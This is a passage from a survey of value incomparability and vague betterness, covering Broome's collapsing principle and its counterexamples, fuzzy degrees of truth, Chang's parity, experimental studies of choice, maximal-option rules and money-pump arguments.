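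They also give some orderings more weight than others, for instance because those orderings are more reasonable. They find these weights by working backwards from the value judgements they accept. This removes the puzzle about whether to spread shares over percentages or ratios, but the resulting degrees summarise those judgements and so cannot also be independent evidence for them.

### The collapsing principle

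Anyone who reads the numbers as degrees of truth has to deal with Broome's collapsing principle. The principle applies to any comparative, such as "redder" or "better", and has two forms.

- Special form: suppose "y is better than x" is false, while "x is better than y" is at least not false. Then x is better.
- General form: whenever "x is better than y" is truer than "y is better than x", x is better.

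Broome supports both by pointing out that the slightest asymmetry is enough for a comparative, as when one object is heavier because it tips the scales a little. He also uses an example in which Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians, must choose a name for the next one. Suppose it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. Exe should plainly get the suburb, and Broome thinks this could not be so plain unless Exe were greater. The principle covers only pairs of opposite comparisons; as Broome notes, someone who is more dead than alive need not be dead.

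As with the job candidates, the special form implies that if some churches are definitely neither more nor less impressive than Stonehenge, nor equally impressive, the zone containing them has sharp edges. Broome finds it hard to believe in a sharp edge that nobody can detect.

Broome also doubts that ordinary comparatives have definite gaps at all. An invented relation, "mucheavier than", holds when one object is more than a kilo heavier than another. This is a semiorder with a threshold of one kilo, but he regards it as only part of the real comparative, "heavier than", much as the cut at 0.75 on the logistic function keeps only part of the information in the underlying scores.

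The general form of the principle is more damaging to numerical degrees. A+ is better than B to degree 0.65, and B is better than A+ to degree 0.35, so the principle makes A+ better outright. The same goes for every research score above 8, and every score below 8 makes the candidate worse. The two degrees are equal only at 8, so the zone from 6.67 to 10 shrinks to one point, as in a complete ranking. More generally, if one degree rises along a chain while the other falls, they can be equal at most at one point. The zone survives only if both degrees stay equal throughout it, for example at 0.5, but then neither comparison becomes truer as the score rises within the zone.

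When the two degrees add up to 1, the general form is the same as the cut at one half. It therefore makes C better than D, D better than E, and E better than C. This violates the transitivity of "better than", which Broome regards as a principle of logic. So someone who takes degrees of truth from shares of weights has to give up the general form or stop treating the degrees as numbers.

### Clocks, cavaliers and holidays

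The special form has met several counterexamples. Erik Carlson's *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) describes two alarm clocks that are identical except that one is waterproof. It may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better, since few ever get wet. The ordinary clock is certainly not better, so the principle implies that the waterproof one is, which contradicts the supposed indeterminacy.

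Broome replied that it could not be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, avoids this reply with an example of two cavaliers who differ only in their hair. Baldness definitely makes a cavalier worse. One of the two is definitely not bald, and the other is borderline bald. The balding cavalier is not better, but it seems indeterminate whether he is worse.

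Luke Elson goes further and derives a contradiction from the principle. He prefers large countries for holidays but otherwise has no preference between countries. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Suppose that 40 per cent of the acceptable ways to sharpen "large" include France. Then France is better than Ireland to degree 0.4 and ties with it on the rest, while China is better than France to degree 0.6. The principle raises both degrees to 1. France would then have to be definitely large, to be definitely better than Ireland, and also definitely not large, to be definitely worse than China.

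Gustafsson thinks one can avoid the contradiction by allowing a borderline large country to be better than one that is not large, though he still rejects the principle because of the cavaliers. Broome answers in his 2022 chapter that France and Ireland are equally good on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France, so France is not definitely better. This seems right for the preference Elson describes, which is only for countries that count as large. The contradiction would not arise for a traveller who enjoys every extra square mile.

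Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, weaken the principle's conclusion to avoid such cases. On their version, when "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" is not, it follows only that x is either better than y or equally good. France and Ireland meet this condition on every sharpening, and so do the cavaliers. The weaker principle still excludes definite gaps, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it. The examples of the tipping scales and the Canberra suburb supported the conclusion that one option is better, but it is much less obvious whether they support the conclusion that it is either better or equally good.

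### Degrees that do not form a line

Broome's own defence of the zone uses Adam Morton's idea that two degrees of truth may be incomparable. Broome proposes that one statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on some further sharpening. "A+ is better than B" is true at all weights above 47.1 per cent, and "A is better than B" only above 50 per cent, so the first is truer. But "A+ is better than B" and "B is better than A+" are true at different weights, and neither set of weights includes the other, so on this proposal neither statement is truer. The general principle then does not apply, and both candidates stay in the zone.

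Fuzzy set theory can accommodate this. J. A. Goguen replaced numbers with other ordered grades in 1967, and a simple version uses phrases such as "a little" and "very much". Piggins and Salles point out that Broome's principle requires grades that are only partly ordered. In the candidates example, the grade could be the set of weights at which a statement is true, instead of the size of that set, so the choice between percentages and ratios would make no difference.

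Broome's principle also forces the degree of truth to jump at the top edge of the zone. Near the top of the zone, it seems nearly true that a candidate is better than B and nearly false that B is better than her. Broome admits that these two degrees are plainly comparable, so by his principle she would be better outright and not in the zone. No candidate in the zone can therefore be nearly better than B. Broome finds this jump hard to believe too, but accepts it as the lesser of two evils.

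A separate objection is to how fuzzy logic treats "and". It usually gives "P and Q" the smaller of the two degrees of truth. Since A is better than B to degree 0.5 and B is better than A to degree 0.5, it is half true that each is better than the other. Piggins and Salles describe the same problem for "this person is poor and not poor", and remark that someone who rejects the idea that every statement is either true or false may not feel bound by the law against contradictions. That reply doesn't help much here, because a department can be quite unsure which candidate is better without being at all tempted to think that each is better than the other.

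The Łukasiewicz rule, which adds the degrees and subtracts 1, correctly gives 0. But it gives only 0.15 for "A is better than B and A+ is better than B", which is true at half the weights. No rule that uses only the two degrees can be right in general. "A is better than B" should have degree 0.5 when joined with itself and 0 when joined with its opposite, even though both input degrees are 0.5 in each case. The remedy is to count the weights at which both statements hold.

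Minimum has a further drawback when one also needs "not". As *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* explains, the corresponding negation takes only the values 0 and 1, so the negation of a statement true to degree 0.01 is wholly false.

### The student who stayed and then left

Broome's 2022 case for vagueness relies less on the collapsing principle and more on choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. The next day, only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to leave. Neither decision looks wrong on its own, but he ends up making a more dangerous journey than he could have.

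If staying is definitely unranked with both journeys, each decision was permissible. Broome considers several accounts of what went wrong, including the tendency of intentions to persist and the requirement that preferences not be circular, but finds that none of them rules out an honest change of mind.

If betterness is vague, however, and each sharpening is a complete ranking, the student definitely did something impermissible. The safe journey is better than the dangerous one on every sharpening, so on each one either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous journey. There may be no answer to which of his two decisions was impermissible. Broome does not conclude that he was bound to stay on the second day. He may have been correcting his first mistake, though by a worse journey.

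Suppose the department prefers B to A+ and then, after A+ withdraws, prefers A to B. The first decision is wrong at weights above 47.1 per cent, and the second is wrong at weights below 50 per cent. At least one decision is therefore wrong at every weight in the range, and both are wrong in about 15 per cent of the range.

The argument works only if every sharpening is a complete ranking. In 1997 Broome proved only that at least one must be, and thought it reasonable to suppose that the rest are too. If a sharpening had gaps, the student could make both decisions without fault on that sharpening, and it would no longer be definite that he went wrong. A defender of definite gaps is unlikely to accept that every sharpening is complete.

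Chang replies in the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited, and draws the opposite lesson from such cases. Someone might turn down a banking career for one in interior design, then change her mind after the banking job has lost its bonus. Chang calls the loss "normative leakage" and holds that it is rationally permissible. She argues that if one option were always at least as good as the other, reasons would settle every detail of a life, down to when to toss a coin. In hard choices, people can commit to an option, which creates a new reason for it, or drift into one. They can also change direction later, even when they lose something by doing so.

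Chang's other objection is that stipulation can settle vague cases but not hard comparisons. If it is vague whether Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald. Deciding to call banking the better career settles nothing. The same is true when a teacher wonders which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, so high stakes are not the reason. Chang argues that if stipulation fails here because "better" guides action and "bald" does not, then vagueness does not explain the difficulty.

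This objection is stronger for careers than for the department, which might well settle what it wants from a colleague by agreeing on a weight of 50 per cent. Stipulation also settles less about baldness than Chang suggests, since it decides how to use a word without changing any facts about Statham's hair. But people comparing careers usually want to know more than how to use a word, and anyone defending an account based on vagueness has to say what else those people want to know.

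Chang also questions whether Broome's chains always exist. A small change to a career may introduce a new consideration, or spoil a combination of qualities that worked well together, so the versions may not form a series from worse to better. Chang's own argument for parity uses a similar series, but it needs only one such series to exist, while Broome's conclusion covers every hard case. The doubt seems slight for a job whose salary rises by a dollar at a time.

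Broome's remaining argument is that vagueness explains why betterness seems graded inside the zone. In a zone of definite gaps, he says, the safe and the dangerous journey have the same standing relative to staying, although one is clearly better than the other. He allows that further apparatus could supply the missing gradation. Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees of commensurability do this, since more permissible orderings can rank the safe journey above staying than rank the dangerous journey above staying. Gradation is therefore a weak reason to prefer vagueness, and the case for vagueness depends mainly on whether the student did something wrong.

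### Where the sharp edge goes

Degrees do soften the boundary in one respect. As a candidate's research score rises from 9.9 to 9.99 and then to 10, the degree to which she is better than B rises from 0.98 to 0.998 to 1. No increase of a tenth of a mark raises that degree by as much as 0.05. The unanimity rule, by contrast, switches from "not better" to "better" at 10.

There is still an exact score at which the degree first reaches 1, and it depends on the lower limit of 40 per cent. Letting research have any weight between 0 and 100 per cent, with very small shares for weights near the extremes, removes this cutoff too. A+ is still better than A to degree 1, because she has the higher total at every weight. Her comparison with B no longer has a sharp cutoff anywhere, since raising her research score brings the degree closer to 1 but never all the way. But then neither candidate is ever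 definitely better when one leads in research and the other in teaching. Even someone with 100 for research and 7.9 for teaching is not quite definitely better than B, who has 4 and 8.

The degrees themselves are also precise, and it is hard to see what could make them correct. A+ is better than B to degree 0.65 if one spreads the shares evenly over percentages, but to degree 0.73 if one spreads them over ratios. Using grades that are only partly ordered avoids this problem, but such grades cannot express that A+ is closer to being better than B than B is to being better than A+.

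Turning degrees of betterness into a yes-or-no answer requires a cutoff, which brings back a sharp boundary. If shares are spread evenly over the original range, a cutoff of 0.75 puts the boundary at a research score of 8.89, and a cutoff of 0.9 puts it at 9.52. A department that calls a candidate "better" only above 0.9 would have to apply the word to someone with a score of 9.53 but not to someone with 9.52.

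## What people say and choose when an option is slightly improved

The case against a complete ranking rests on judgements that philosophers have mostly assumed other people share. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to imagine choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist. Participants could answer that the legal career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The next question added two extra holidays to the legal career, and the last compared the legal career with and without those holidays.

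At first, 42 of the 99 people found neither career better, and 33 of those 42 gave the same answer when the legal career came with extra holidays. Another 97 people compared careers at two equally successful law firms. Almost all found neither better, but 85 per cent of those favoured one firm once it offered the extra holidays. A bonus of one dollar gave similar results. Of the people undecided between going out with friends and doing sport, 60 per cent stayed undecided when the dollar was added to one option, but 77 per cent of those undecided between two fitness clubs then favoured the one with the dollar.

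People therefore treat options of different kinds differently from near-duplicates. Messerli and Reuter think this refutes Donald Regan's view that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal. They argue that uncertainty about the future cannot explain the results, because most people know what an evening with friends is like. They also argue that anyone who had overlooked a tiny difference should notice it once one option improves. But the uncertainty need not be about a tiny difference. Someone who has no idea whether law or art would suit her better will still have no idea if one of them comes with two extra holidays, and participants could not choose "I don't know" as an answer.

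### Did they violate transitivity?

Of the 33 people who twice found neither career better, 20 (61 per cent) also said that the holidays made the legal career better. In the version with friends and sport the figure was 71 per cent, and only that figure was significantly above half. Messerli and Reuter say that these people violated transitivity. They mean negative transitivity, the rule that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Complete rankings satisfy this rule, but strict partial orders need not. The 20 people's judgements about what is better are transitive in the ordinary sense, and they form the single improvement pattern, which even a semiorder can represent.

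Concluding that the two careers were not equally good for these people also requires PI-transitivity, as Raleigh pointed out when Messerli and Reuter denied it. Participants could not answer "equally good", so some of those who ticked "neither better nor worse" may have meant a tie. Their answers are as consistent with intransitive ties as with gaps.

Only about a fifth of the 99 made all three judgements, and more than half ranked the two careers straight away. The small-improvement argument requires only that there be some pair of options a given person cannot rank, so this result does not count against it. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), Reuter and Messerli let people choose their own pairs. They asked 151 participants to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study for which they "could not tell" which was better, and then offered a 5 per cent discount on one.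 Another 161 people named two countries to live in, for either one year or 25 years, and were then offered an extra dollar a week in one of them.

Except for the law firms and fitness clubs, the table covers everyone who found neither option better, with or without the bonus, and then judged whether the bonus improved the option.

| Choice and bonus | Found neither better both times | Of these, thought the bonus improved the option itself |
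|---|---|---|
| Law or art, two holidays | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Friends or sport, $1 | 24 | 17 (71%) |
| Two drinks, 5% discount | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Two events, 5% discount | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Two courses, 5% discount | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Two countries for a year, $1 a week | 39 | 13 (33%) |
| Two countries for 25 years, $1 a week | 42 | 22 (52%) |

Across all seven choices, about half of these people made the third judgement, that A+ is better than A. The rest said the bonus made no difference to A, which is compatible with a complete ranking in which all three options tie.

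Reuter and Messerli conclude that people show the full pattern mainly when a choice is important. The evidence is fairly weak. The differences between courses and the other two choices have p-values of 0.035 and 0.022, but neither is significant after correcting for three comparisons. The difference between one year and 25 years has a p-value of 0.084. The amount of money also rose with the importance of the choice. A dollar a week comes to $52 over one year but $1,300 over 25, and 5 per cent of a course fee is far more than 5 per cent of the price of a drink.

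In a follow-up, Reuter and Messerli asked 103 new people only the last question, whether the discounted drink, event or course was better than the same one at full price. Between 85 and 91 per cent said that it was. So the discount was large enough to count, and a fixed threshold cannot explain why people ignored it in the longer questionnaire, where the two options were the same. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people who had just dismissed the discount as irrelevant went on comparing on the same coarse scale, as in Hsieh's account of clumps. Participants may also have wanted to sound consistent. Either way, the low figures for drinks and events are poor evidence against the judgement that a cheaper drink is better than the same drink at full price.

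### How many holidays would it take?

Messerli and Reuter also tried to measure incomparability. They asked 155 people to compare a career in law with one in architecture, and 71 found neither better. About half of these said how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, would make them choose law, and the rest said how many would make them choose architecture. All of them rated how important holidays were to them.

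Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if two careers are strictly incomparable, someone who picks the one with more holidays can only be choosing on the basis of the holidays. People who care a lot about holidays should then need fewer extra days to pick that career. On average, participants said they would need about nine, and this number had almost no correlation with how important holidays were to them (−0.07). Messerli and Reuter therefore favour views on which the careers are comparable, either through Chang's parity or through the "rough equality" of Derek Parfit and James Griffin.

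This does not follow, because we should expect the same correlation if those views are true. Suppose law becomes the better career once its holidays add 10 units of value. Someone who values a day off at 2 units needs five days, and someone who values it at 1 unit needs ten. That is true whether the careers were initially on a par, roughly equal or incomparable. The missing correlation is a puzzle for all these views, and the most likely explanation is that the ratings were noisy or the sample was too small. With 71 answers, even a true correlation of −0.3 would be compatible with the result. The scale also did not let respondents answer that no number of holidays would be enough, which a believer in strict incomparability might have wanted to say.

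### Tossing a coin

The philosopher Peter Schaber claims that people will happily toss a coin between two exactly equal options, but not between two that are only roughly equal. Chang claims that people should not settle hard choices by tossing a coin, because such choices are opportunities to commit oneself to an option.

Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people whether a coin toss would be an appropriate way to choose between the drinks, events or courses they had named. Of those not swayed by a discount, 58 per cent said yes, compared with 65 per cent of those who were. The difference was not significant for any of the three choices, though the groups were small. The stakes seemed to matter more. Seventy-five per cent of people choosing a country for one year accepted a coin toss, but only half of those choosing for 25 years did. One participant who rejected a coin toss for choosing a course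 of study wrote, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance."

These results count against Schaber. Reuter and Messerli accept that the results leave Chang's claim open, since a majority can be wrong about how one ought to choose. For the same reason, the answers do not settle which career is better. The questionnaires used the word "better", but Messerli and Reuter wanted people to report their own preferences, not which preferences they would find permissible. On Rabinowicz's account, someone can prefer law and still think that neither career is better, and a tick in one of three boxes does not show whether she was reporting a preference or a judgement about which is better. A survey can show that many people's preferences do not form a complete ranking, and it can refute a philosopher's claim about what "we" would all judge, but one has to look at people's reasons to tell whether those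 who ranked law above art were right.

### Tversky's gambles

Answers to imaginary questions may also differ from real choices, but real choices are hard to interpret because people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky studied this with five gambles, each offering a slightly better chance of winning than the one before but a smaller prize. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, describe how he screened 18 students and kept eight. These eight had tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles in the series, but the better chance between the two gambles at opposite ends. They then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

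Tversky thought that they might be following a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Someone following this rule chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than a threshold, and otherwise chooses the one with the bigger prize. If the threshold is 2/24 and each gamble has a 1/24 higher chance of winning but a smaller prize than the one before, the rule favours gamble 1 over gamble 2, gamble 2 over gamble 4, and gamble 4 over gamble 1. Despite its name, this is not a semiorder. Ranking the gambles by chance alone, with the same threshold, gives a semiorder, but using prizes to rank the remaining pairs produces this cycle, and a semiorder, like any strict partial order, cannot contain cycles.

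Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and he found significant cycles in the preferences of five of the eight students. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test. Under their corrected test, only one student's cycles were significant.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting majorities at all. They imagine an academic who always prefers the closer meeting place but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Every choice follows a complete ranking by distance, but over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form the same circle as in the example of the three job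 candidates, with days in place of weights.

They ask instead whether a changing mixture of complete rankings could have produced the choices. With up to five options, such a mixture could have if the choice frequencies satisfy the Łukasiewicz condition, where the share of times people choose x over y replaces the degree to which x is better. Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 data sets from earlier experiments on groups of people. Twelve broke the condition, but only four did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance.

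This result is little evidence for or against gaps in people's preferences, because participants had to pick one option from every pair, even if they could not rank the two. Later experiments let participants answer that they preferred neither option. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, concluded that people's choices fit complete rankings, with ties, that vary from one occasion to another. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, compared such rankings with lexicographic semiorders for each participant. Complete rankings best described most participants' choices, and lexicographic semiorders best described those of a substantial minority. The comparison did not include interval orders or partial orders with gaps.

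Psychologists still disagree about the cycles. Michael Birnbaum supposes that people have one set of preferences throughout a block of trials and sometimes make errors, rather than drawing a new ranking for every choice. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications, and found that a model that allows cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants about whom their models made predictions.

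If Ranyard and colleagues are right, some people's choices fit neither a complete ranking nor any strict partial order. But Tversky's gambles don't test small improvements, because each step along the series raises the chance of winning and lowers the prize.

### Choosing more than one

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) tested semiorders, interval orders and partial orders directly. Participants chose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, copying strings of letters and a memory exercise. They saw all 11 menus of two or more tasks and could pick as many tasks from each as they liked. A computer then drew one of their picks at random. In one round, they also earned a bonus that rose with the number of picks, up to one cent for picking everything on the menu, which gave someone who liked two tasks equally a reason to pick both.

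| Model | Share of 180 participants it fits, no bonus | With the one-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 44% | 40% |
| Semiorder | 45% | 42% |
| Interval order | 45% | 42% |
| Strict partial order | 45% | 42% |
| Threshold that varies with the menu | 82% | 91% |

With the bonus, the three models that allow intransitive ties or gaps each fit only three or four more people than a complete ranking did, and they were the same few people each time. Most of the others changed their standards from one menu to the next. A model with a different threshold for each menu can fit that behavior, but a model that flexible is bound to fit more people.

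The bonus also affected the answers. Participants whose choices fitted a complete ranking treated an average of 1.7 of the six pairs of tasks as ties without the bonus and 2.9 with it. Some of them may have given up a slight preference for a fraction of a cent. Someone who cannot rank two tasks may also pick both, as someone who likes them equally does, so the method does not separate indifference from inability to rank.

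Other economists have tried to separate the two by letting people postpone their choice. An indifferent person loses nothing by taking either option, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants faced 75 menus of lotteries, each with the option "I'm not choosing now". If a participant took that option and the menu was later drawn for payment, she had to choose then and lost 0.5 euros or pounds, up to a tenth of her earnings. She might accept this cost because she has no favourite, or because finding her favourite takes too much effort. An earlier experiment with headphones, which Bouacida describes, is similarly ambiguous, because people who paid to postpone their choice could look at the headphones first. Of those who could postpone, 73 per cent chose consistently with a complete ranking, compared with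 54 per cent of those who had to choose at once.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) makes it free to report indifference. Participants start with a sum of money, and anyone who selects every option on a menu keeps the whole sum and receives one of the options at random. An indifferent person has no reason to hide her indifference but also no strong reason to reveal it, a problem that Bouacida's bonus addresses.

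Paying for a random choice is more surprising than paying for a delay, since neither a clear preference nor indifference would explain it. Qiu and Ong found that many people would pay for one in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An unfair offer sets the second player's interest in money against her sense of fairness. Qiu, Li and colleagues instead charged participants a little to choose a particular option and nothing to let a computer choose. Most participants let the computer choose at least sometimes, but an indifferent person would have done the same.

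People may also randomise to hedge, which is compatible with a complete ranking. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) therefore worked out the set of choices that broad classes of complete preferences allow, and treated any choice outside that set as a sign that the person could not rank the options. Many of the choices that conflict with standard expected-utility theory fell outside that set. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* used an experiment designed to distinguish the explanations, and attributed most randomising to stochastic choice and only a small proportion to incomplete preferences. Both papers found some inability to rank, but they disagree about how much behaviour it explains.

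### A bonus on each side

None of these experiments asked one person for all four judgements in the two-way improvement pattern, which interval orders rule out and general partial orders allow. Messerli and Reuter gave each participant a bonus on one side only. Bouacida used four different jobs, none of them an improved version of another, but choices among them could still have had the same structure. For example, someone might have preferred adding to copying, and spelling to the memory exercise, and had no other preferences. The choices could also have shown the repeated improvement pattern. Nobody's choices fitted either pattern, since everyone whose choices fitted a partial order also fitted a semiorder. A proper test would offer two jobs, each at two rates of pay.

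The question about law and architecture comes closest, because Messerli and Reuter randomly assigned people to say how many extra holidays would make them choose law, or how many would make them choose architecture. Suppose that one extra day off definitely improves either career. If a person's preferences form an interval order, there must then be at least one of the two careers that she would choose over the other if it alone came with the extra day. So the shares of the law group and the architecture group who asked for no more than one day should add up to at least 100 per cent, allowing for chance.

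The published figures rule this out for the people in the sample. The law group asked for 11.4 days on average (standard deviation 6.6) and the architecture group for 7.0 days (standard deviation 5.2). A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a sample can lie far below its average, implies that at most 29 per cent of the law group and 42 per cent of the architecture group asked for a day or less. These percentages add up to 71, so some of these people probably had preferences that no interval order can represent.

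The inference assumes that people named the smallest number of days that would persuade them, but they may have asked for more, as if bargaining with an employer. It also assumes that they would have counted a single day as an improvement. Most people probably would if asked only that, but many of those who had just dismissed a discount on a drink then said that the discounted drink was no better than the same drink at full price.

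## Choosing from a menu and trading one step at a time

A department that cannot rank two candidates still has to hire someone. It can look first for an optimal option, one that is at least as good as everything else on the menu. If gaps in the ranking leave no option optimal, the standard solution, as Rabinowicz explains, is to choose a maximal option, one that nothing else on the menu is better than.

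Every finite menu has at least one maximal option, which can be found by starting from any option and repeatedly moving to a better one. Because "better than" is transitive and never holds in both directions, the moves cannot return to an earlier option. Since the menu is finite, they must eventually stop at a maximal option.

### Which options survive

| Structure | An option is maximal if | Menu | Maximal options |
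|---|---|---|---|
| Semiorder | its score is no more than one threshold below the top score | Legal career (0), philosophical career (0.6), better-paid legal career (1.2) | Philosophical career, better-paid legal career |
| Interval order | its upper end is no lower than the highest lower end | Australia [10, 15], Australia with $1,000 [110, 115], South Africa [10, 112] | Australia with $1,000, South Africa |
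| Partial order from several utility functions | no other option scores higher on all of them | Candidates A, A+, B and B+ | A+, B+ |

None of these rules requires a complete ranking, but none of them settles which of the maximal options to take.

This also limits what an observer can learn from someone's choice. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, as in an interval order. If a voter picks one candidate, we can infer only that this candidate's upper utility is at least as high as every rival's lower utility. Overall vote shares therefore only bound the distribution of the two utilities. With a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, an outside influence on choices that is unrelated to preferences), one can still reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to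 the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

Maximality can permit too many options. Suppose a third candidate scores 5.9 for both research and teaching, while A scores 8 and 4 and B scores 4 and 8. Her total is 5.9 at every weight. She beats A when research counts for less than 47.5 per cent and beats B when it counts for more than 52.5 per cent, so neither is better than her, and maximality permits choosing her. Rabinowicz considers a stricter test, on which an option is worth choosing only if some permissible ordering places nothing above it. The third candidate fails this test because at every weight either A or B has a total of at least 6.

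There is still something to be said for her. Her total is never more than 0.5 below the best one, while A and B can each fall 0.8 behind, so a department that mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake might hire her. (A coin toss between A and B would have a higher average total than hers at every weight, though.)

With fuzzy relations, being maximal is a matter of degree. Orlovsky proposed the best-known choice rule in 1978. It uses R(x, y), the degree to which x is at least as good as y. The margin by which a rival y dominates x is R(y, x) − R(x, y). The degree of non-dominance of x is 1 minus the largest such margin over all rivals, or 1 if no margin is positive. The rule selects the options with the highest degree of non-dominance.

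For the candidates, R can be the share of weights at which one has at least as high a total as the other.

| Menu | Degrees of non-dominance | Orlovsky's rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B, B+ | A and B: 0; A+ and B+: 1 | A+ and B+ |
| A, B, compromise candidate | A and B: 1; compromise: 0.75 | A and B |
| C, D, E (the three candidates in a circle) | 2/3 each | All three |
| A+, B | A+: 1; B: 0.71 | A+ |

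The rule handles the cycle well because it treats the three options as tied instead of cycling through them. If the degrees satisfy minimum transitivity, every finite menu has at least one option with a degree of 1.

The last row shows a drawback of Orlovsky's rule. It selects A+ because A+ wins at 65 per cent of the weights, even though the unanimity rule leaves A+ and B unranked. With only two options and degrees that add up to 1, Orlovsky's rule always gives the same answer as the cut at one half. The department could keep B as a candidate by considering everyone with a degree of at least 0.7, but it would then have to explain why it chose 0.7 rather than 0.75.

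### Rankings recovered from third options

Two unranked options may compare differently with a third. Suppose someone has to choose between the original legal career, A, and the philosophical career, B, and the better-paid legal career, A+, is no longer available. A+ is better than A but not better than B, which seems to count in B's favour. Scott and Suppes use comparisons of this kind to order the options in a semiorder. Here, the single fact that A+ is better than A is enough to produce a complete ranking, with A+ first, B second and A third.

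This ranking is of little use for careers. Suppose the philosophical career, B, had received the raise instead. B+ would then be better than B but not better than A, so the same method would place A above B. The ranking would therefore depend on which career had received the raise. The method works much better for cups of coffee because they lie on a single scale of sweetness, so comparisons with a third cup can reveal differences too small to taste directly.

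An interval order gives two complete rankings, one based on which options each option is better than and the other on which options are better than it. For example, the options could be the trip to Australia with no bonus, a $100 bonus or a $200 bonus, and the trip to South Africa, which is unranked with all three.

| Place | By what the trip is better than | By what is better than the trip |
|---|---|---|
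| 1 | Australia with $200 | Australia with $200 and South Africa (tied) |
| 2 | Australia with $100 | Australia with $100 |
| 3 | Australia and South Africa (tied) | Australia |

The two rankings order South Africa and Australia with $100 differently. The first goes by the lower ends of the intervals, so it may suit a cautious traveller, while the second goes by the upper ends and may suit an optimist. The interval order gives no reason to use one ranking instead of the other.

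If South Africa can also come with a bonus, the two-way improvement pattern doesn't give a complete ranking. Each trip with a bonus is better only than the same trip without it, so neither one's list of worse trips contains the other's, and the two trips with bonuses remain unordered. The two trips without bonuses are also unordered. The method does rank Australia with the bonus above South Africa without it, but this ranking can disappear if we add a slightly worse South African trip, because the original South African trip is better than the added one and Australia with the bonus may not be.

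The trips could be ranked by counting how many others each is better than, which is one for a trip with a bonus and zero for a trip without. But a travel agent could then move Australia up the ranking by adding several poor Australian trips to the brochure.

Third options are more useful for telling a tie from a gap. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this distinction needs some practical test, since relabelling all the ties in a complete ranking as gaps would not make the person who holds it any easier to exploit. His test is to make one of the two options slightly worse, which he calls "souring". This always breaks a tie but may leave a gap in place.

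### Ten small losses

Suppose someone accepts every swap unless the new option is worse than what she has. Her preferences are a semiorder with a threshold of 1, and her job scores 9. An employer offers her a job that scores 8.1. The difference of 0.9 is below the threshold, so the new job is not worse and she takes it. After nine more offers, each 0.9 lower than the last, she has a job that scores 0. Luce's coffee drinker, who cannot taste a difference of 20 places, would get from his favourite cup to the sweetest one in 20 swaps.

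She clearly prefers the first job to the last, and would give up anything worth less than 8 points to get it back. The series could then begin again.

In a partial order, two swaps can leave someone worse off than at the start. A traveller swaps Australia with a $100 bonus for South Africa, which is not worse, and then swaps South Africa for Australia without the bonus. Chang calls this a value pump. It cannot happen with ties in a complete ranking, where any series of swaps between equally good options ends with something as good as the first.

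In the 2005 paper, Chang concludes that what a person may choose depends on their earlier choices. Someone choosing only between South Africa and plain Australia may take either. But if they have already given up Australia with the bonus, taking plain Australia would be irrational. This is stricter than Chang's later view that people may change direction even when they lose something by it.

Rationality does not require the traveller to make these swaps. Gustafsson calls such money pumps non-forcing and distinguishes them from forcing ones, in which rationality requires the victim to accept every trade. A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money, because the traveller may stop after the first of the two swaps, when the dealer has only exchanged one trip for another.

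The pump can force the traveller to swap if the unranked trips are tied and an extra cent is enough to break a tie. The dealer offers South Africa plus a cent for Australia with the bonus. The trips were tied, so the cent makes the offer better and she has to accept. The dealer then offers plain Australia plus another cent for South Africa, and she has to accept again. She has now exchanged the $100 bonus for two cents. Van Hees and colleagues associate this kind of danger with the description without gaps. If there are gaps between the trips, a cent does not oblige her to swap.

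In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves a general version for cases without uncertainty. If someone's preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, no series of offers can force her into a sure loss, even if she never looks ahead. She can still end up with one, as the traveller did.

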